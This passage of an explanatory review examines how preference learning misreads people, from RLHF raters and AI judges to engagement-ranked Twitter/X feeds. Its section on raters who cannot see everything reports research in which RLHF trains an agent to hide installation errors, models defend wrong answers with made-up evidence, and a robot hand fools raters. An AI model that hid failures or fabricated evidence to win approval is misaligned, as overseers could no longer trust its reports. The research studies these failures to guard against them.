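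They also used known answers. They used 20 labelled examples of each bias in the larger collection to find the types of bias on which the judge tended to be wrong, and reversed its scores for those. They chose θ and k by testing which values best separated correct choices from biased ones. Developers often have no known correct answers for ordinary chatbot requests, and the judge may share the raters' bias. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* notes that GPT-4 also favours long answers as a judge.

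### Raters who cannot see everything

An unbiased rater can also reward the wrong behaviour because they don't know what the system did. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The rater sees only a log of messages. The agent can install CUDA normally or add a command that hides error messages.

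Installing the driver is worth 1 to the rater. Installing CUDA as well adds 10, while a failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. Attempts to install CUDA succeed half the time. If the log mentions only the driver, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent never tried to install CUDA, for a total of 1, or that it hid a failed attempt, for a total of −5. The rater therefore values this log at −2 on average.

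| What happens | True value | Value to the rater, given the log |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | −5 | −2 |
| Average if the agent shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average if the agent hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors, and Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons would not prevent this. The agent would learn to show errors only if the rater thought there was more than a 5 in 6 chance that a log without a CUDA message meant a hidden failure. The rater suspects a hidden failure but does not consider it that likely.

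Too much suspicion causes a different problem. For example, an agent can install a package quietly or with a long report that the rater would prefer not to read. If the rater tends to assume that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to produce the report. Lang and colleagues call this problem overjustification and the earlier one deceptive inflation. They prove that at least one of the two must occur if each situation always produces the same observation and training on the raters' choices replaces the best behaviour with something worse.

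The risk extends beyond hidden log messages. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to defend wrong answers more convincingly, using made-up or selective evidence. Human approval rose, but accuracy barely improved.

A system with an accurate model of the rater's beliefs can sometimes correct for the missing information. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) discuss a simulated robot hand that learned to hover in front of a ball because raters watching a video thought it had grasped the ball. A system that modelled this mistaken belief could treat the raters' approval as evidence that they wanted the ball grasped. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to represent what raters believe, but their paper is theoretical and they don't test this.

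Lang and colleagues tried a simple version of the correction on four small simulated problems. A system that knew the rater's exact beliefs found the best behaviour in three of them, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. It failed on the fourth, the CUDA example above. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the system can learn only the average value of the two kinds of success from the ratings. It can then greatly overvalue success with errors hidden, and learn to hide them again. Showing the rater which commands the agent ran would supply the missing information.

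### When is it legitimate to correct a rater?

All these corrections assume that someone other than the rater can say what the rating should have been. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model overrules people's explicit choices. They reply that they overrule choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally.

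Whether this reason is good enough depends on why the developer asked for the rating. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority over how the system behaves. Reweighting biased ratings is more legitimate for some of these roles than for others, though Coyne does not discuss it.

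| What the rating is for | Coyne's example | When correcting it is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Whenever the designers disagree |
| Evidence about an objective fact | Is this medication dosage correct? | When there is good evidence that raters are wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat certain song lyrics? | When the ratings misrepresent what the community thinks |
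| Exercising authority | Should the chatbot take a stance on a disputed election? | When something went wrong with the procedure, but not because the choice seems irrational |

OpenAI researchers used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they preferred raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. If the ratings are meant to capture the researchers' preferences and not the rater's, correcting a rater raises no question of paternalism.

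Horter and colleagues' questions mostly belong in the second row. The puzzle about Linda has a correct answer, and the judgement of a rater who gets it wrong is poor evidence of what it is. But designers need better grounds for discounting a rater's judgement than their own disagreement with it, since a rater with medical training may know more about dosages than they do.

Evidence about a community's views is different, because a bias that most of the community shares is part of what the designers are trying to learn. They can correct for having recruited too many young people, or for raters who misread the question. If they also remove opinions they consider irrational, the result no longer describes the community's views.

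Raters with authority have a right to decide, even if the designers disagree. Designers can still discard an accidental click, show raters the parts of an answer they missed, or ask them to reconsider, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with people choosing between lotteries. But lowering β because a judge finds a choice irrational would take the decision away from the raters. Coyne thinks that a single rater has no such authority, and that a group has it only if it is random or representative and the developer has agreed to be bound by it. Most paid raters would not qualify, so this limit on correction would apply mainly to panels that a developer had set up to make binding decisions.

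Raters could favour long answers in any of these roles, and their ratings would be the same in each. If they are judging accuracy, being swayed by length is a mistake. If they are choosing a style on the designers' behalf, the designers can overrule them. But if the question is which answer they prefer, some of them may want the extra detail, and nobody can check whether the long answer is "truly worse" by 0.5.

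One rating can also mix several roles. InstructGPT's raters were instructed to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could not tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Lowering β for such a rating because of a factual mistake also discards its information about tone or offensiveness. Coyne recommends collecting a separate rating for each quality, with different raters and instructions, but does not say how much each quality should count.

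Coyne also warns against misattribution, in which a developer's public account of the ratings doesn't match how it uses them. A company might announce that a representative panel decided how its chatbot discusses elections, even though an AI judge lowered β for the votes it classified as biased. The public would then hold the panel responsible for a decision the company partly made.

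## Social media feeds trained on clicks

Raters who compare a chatbot's answers know they are giving an opinion, but people scrolling through a social media feed give most of their evidence about what they want without meaning to, by clicking on a post, replying to it or just looking at it for a while. Twitter (now X) receives about 400 million new posts a day, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, and a ranking algorithm has to choose the few hundred that a user reads. The platform aims to keep people entertained so that they see more advertisements, but that aim is too broad to determine which post should come next, so the algorithm predicts engagement instead.

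In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each post, including replying, retweeting and lingering for at least two minutes. It gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Such weights act as a model of the user because they set how strongly each action counts as evidence of what the user wants. They rest on the revealed-preference assumption that people's choices show what they want.

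### An impulsive and a reflective process

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study what happens when that assumption is wrong. They imagine a platform that cares only about its users' welfare, so that any harm comes from its model of the user and not from the pursuit of profit. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been right if it had held salad.

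In the model, posts arrive one at a time and an impulsive process reacts first. With probability p, the post appeals to this process and the user goes straight on to the next post. Otherwise, a reflective process decides whether to stay. Each post is worth v on average to the user until they have had enough, and nothing after that. After each post they value, they still want more with probability q. The user could have gained W by spending the time a post takes on something else. The reflective process also decides whether to open the app at all, and it takes the impulsive process into account, as the sophisticated diner planned around the doughnut shop.

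A session therefore has two parts. For an average of 1/(1 − q) posts, the user gains v − W from each. They then keep scrolling on impulse for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, losing W on each:

average posts per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Take v = 2 and W = 1, and start with a feed that has no impulsive appeal. The platform can change it in two ways:

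| Feed | q | p | Posts per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from five posts to eight. A platform that measures only session length will rate them equally, although the first makes the user better off and the second removes more than half of the benefit they were getting.

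As the platform makes the feed more tempting, sessions get longer until p reaches 5/6, when the user reads ten posts and gains nothing overall. Above 5/6, the user is better off staying away, so session length drops to zero. The platform would see engagement rise steadily until its heaviest users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only temptation varies, the feed with the longest sessions leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

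Tempting posts can benefit users overall, because they may also be better posts. If raising p from 0 to 0.5 also raised v from 2 to 2.4, the net benefit would rise from 5 to 6. To tell whether temptation is helping or harming users, the platform needs some information besides session length. In the model, the decision to open the app would help a little. Users make it on reflection, so it shows that a session is worth something to them, but not how much. Real people also open apps out of habit, which makes this evidence weaker.

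### The "See less often" button

Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, looked for that extra information in people's use of a Twitter button. The work first appeared as Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, and used data from millions of users. Twitter sent users notifications about posts they might like, and they could press "See less often" on any they didn't. Milli treated pressing this button as an anchor, an action whose meaning the designer is willing to assume, and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

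An invented example shows how the anchor helps interpret other actions. Suppose people press the button only on notifications they don't value, and on 10% of those. If they open 200 notifications and press the button on 14 of them, they didn't value about 140 of the 200. Opening a notification would then suggest that they don't value it, which seems odd.

The likely explanation is that people open a notification to find out whether they want it, and so are readier to press the button afterwards. If they press it on 20% of the unwanted notifications they have opened, then only 70 of the 200 were unwanted and they valued the other 65%. Milli found much the same thing in the real data. The estimates became plausible only after the model allowed for people opening notifications before judging them:

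| What the user did | Chance they valued it, ignoring this effect | Chance they valued it, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Liked the post | 67% | 95% |
| Retweeted it | 72% | 96% |
| Looked at it for over 20 seconds | 30% | 99% |

The method also assumes that pressing the button means the same thing whatever the user did beforehand. To estimate how often people open notifications they do and don't value, Milli assumed that nobody valued notifications sent at random and that users valued half of those the algorithm chose. Milli describes this step as a rough heuristic, so the ranking of the actions is probably more reliable than the percentages.

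The figures for replying and for looking at a post are the least credible. Once someone has opened a notification they don't value, the model treats them as equally likely to press the button whether or not they also reply. But a person who is busy writing an angry reply may not bother with the button, and the model will then count the reply as a sign of satisfaction. Someone who can't stop watching a video they will later regret is also unlikely to ask for fewer like it while watching. The anchor can correct for curiosity, because curious people do press the button afterwards, but it can fail to correct for temptation.

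Milli checked whether the estimates were in a sensible order, but not whether they matched what users would say about the same posts. The thesis suggests that comparison as a further test.

### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 US Twitter users for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

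Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site than a chronological feed did. Yet people rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed, while the revealed-preference assumption implies they should have liked them much better. They rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed.

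The tweets chosen by the algorithm also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side. The comparison was with tweets from accounts the participants had chosen to follow, so these differences don't just reflect whom the participants follow.

The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. This may be partly because the researchers could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked by the algorithm. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general, and more of them were Democrats.

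Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with people's broader values. In autumn 2024, 715 US users of X filled in a questionnaire about values such as tradition and caring for others, and a language model identified the values expressed in the posts available to them. The values in posts from accounts they followed correlated at 0.30 on average with the users' own values, while the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated at −0.15.

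Replies may explain part of the difference. People's likes and reposts tended to match their values, but their replies matched much less well, and among Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but each can carry the weight of up to 27 likes, according to the published Twitter code they cite. An algorithm that counts arguments as a sign of enthusiasm will show people more posts to argue with. The evidence for this loop is still thin, because the engagement data came from only 149 people and the study didn't change anyone's feed. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has said that the platform cut such content about tenfold after the study came out, according to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026).

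### Experiments that changed the feed

Two recent field experiments changed what people saw. In one, reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Stalinski used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on those sites and partly replaced them with other social media. In a separate survey experiment, Stalinski found that toxic content made people curious. People can click out of curiosity without wanting to see more of the same, as they did with Twitter's notifications, so the drop in time spent doesn't necessarily mean that they had wanted the toxic posts.

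The other experiment suggests that a feed can alter the behaviour it learns from. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed. Nature Asia reports that those who moved to the algorithmic feed engaged more and became more likely to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following those accounts after the algorithm was turned off. The list of accounts a user follows is therefore partly a product of earlier rankings. The Twitter audit treated that list as a record of deliberate choices, so it may have underestimated the gap between the algorithm's selections and the users' own.

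### Can people's answers be trusted?

Economists have usually trusted people's choices more than their answers to questions, because people give up nothing by answering and their answers may not predict what they will do. Participants may also say what they think the researchers hope to hear, or what fits their self-image. For example, someone who likes to think of themselves as well informed may ask for foreign news and then scroll past it every day. A feed built from their answers would bore them.

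YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. This could mean that heavy users know best what the algorithm is like, or that they are defending a habit.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 24 and found a gap between stated and revealed preferences in 34 of the 38 people they could assess. To reduce the influence of self-image, they then had twenty of these people put together a news feed for an imaginary person. Their feeds had more reliable sources than a feed designed to maximise engagement, and the participants found them more satisfying. Choosing for someone else removes one reason to flatter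 oneself, but people may recommend things to others that they wouldn't enjoy themselves.

The Twitter audit gives some evidence that self-image doesn't fully explain what people say they want. People who wanted to appear fair-minded would presumably have asked to hear more from the other side, but these participants asked to hear less.

*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that behavioural data cannot reveal people's preferences about their own preferences, such as wishing they weren't drawn to clickbait, so a system has to ask about them. That seems too strong, because people sometimes act on such wishes by muting an account or deleting an app. Milli's thesis shows how informative this kind of action can be, using a model in which a person first picks a menu and later picks an item from it under temptation. A system that watches only the later choices and ignores temptation cannot recover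 what the person wanted beforehand. But if it can ask them to compare menus, it can work out their preferences efficiently. For example, someone who prefers a menu with only salad to one with salad and doughnuts reveals that the doughnuts tempt them.

A platform could apply this by letting users choose on Sunday which feed they will get for the rest of the week. Unlike a survey answer, the choice has real consequences, and people make it before the tempting posts appear. If those who say they want less outrage also choose a calmer feed and stay with it, their answers deserve more weight. If they keep switching back, that counts against their answers, though they may just be giving in to temptation. A small study, *CTRL-Rec* (2025), let 19 users of the film site Letterboxd describe in their own words what they wanted. The users found the resulting recommendations more satisfying and more engaging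 than ones based on their past ratings, so what people say they want doesn't always conflict with what engages them.

Researchers could also assign people to different feeds at random and follow them for months, recording whether they come back and whether they regret the time they spent. If people returned more often to a feed where they spent less time per visit, their answers would be hard to explain as mere self-image. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that ranking posts partly by surveys about individual posts can improve retention. Outside researchers have rarely been able to run randomised tests of feeds, but Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, explain how they can now change the ranking on Bluesky, a live network with an open design.

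Even good experiments may find someone who picks the calm feed every Sunday, returns to the old one by Wednesday and regrets neither decision. To choose a feed for that person, a designer would still need a normative assumption about which choice to follow.
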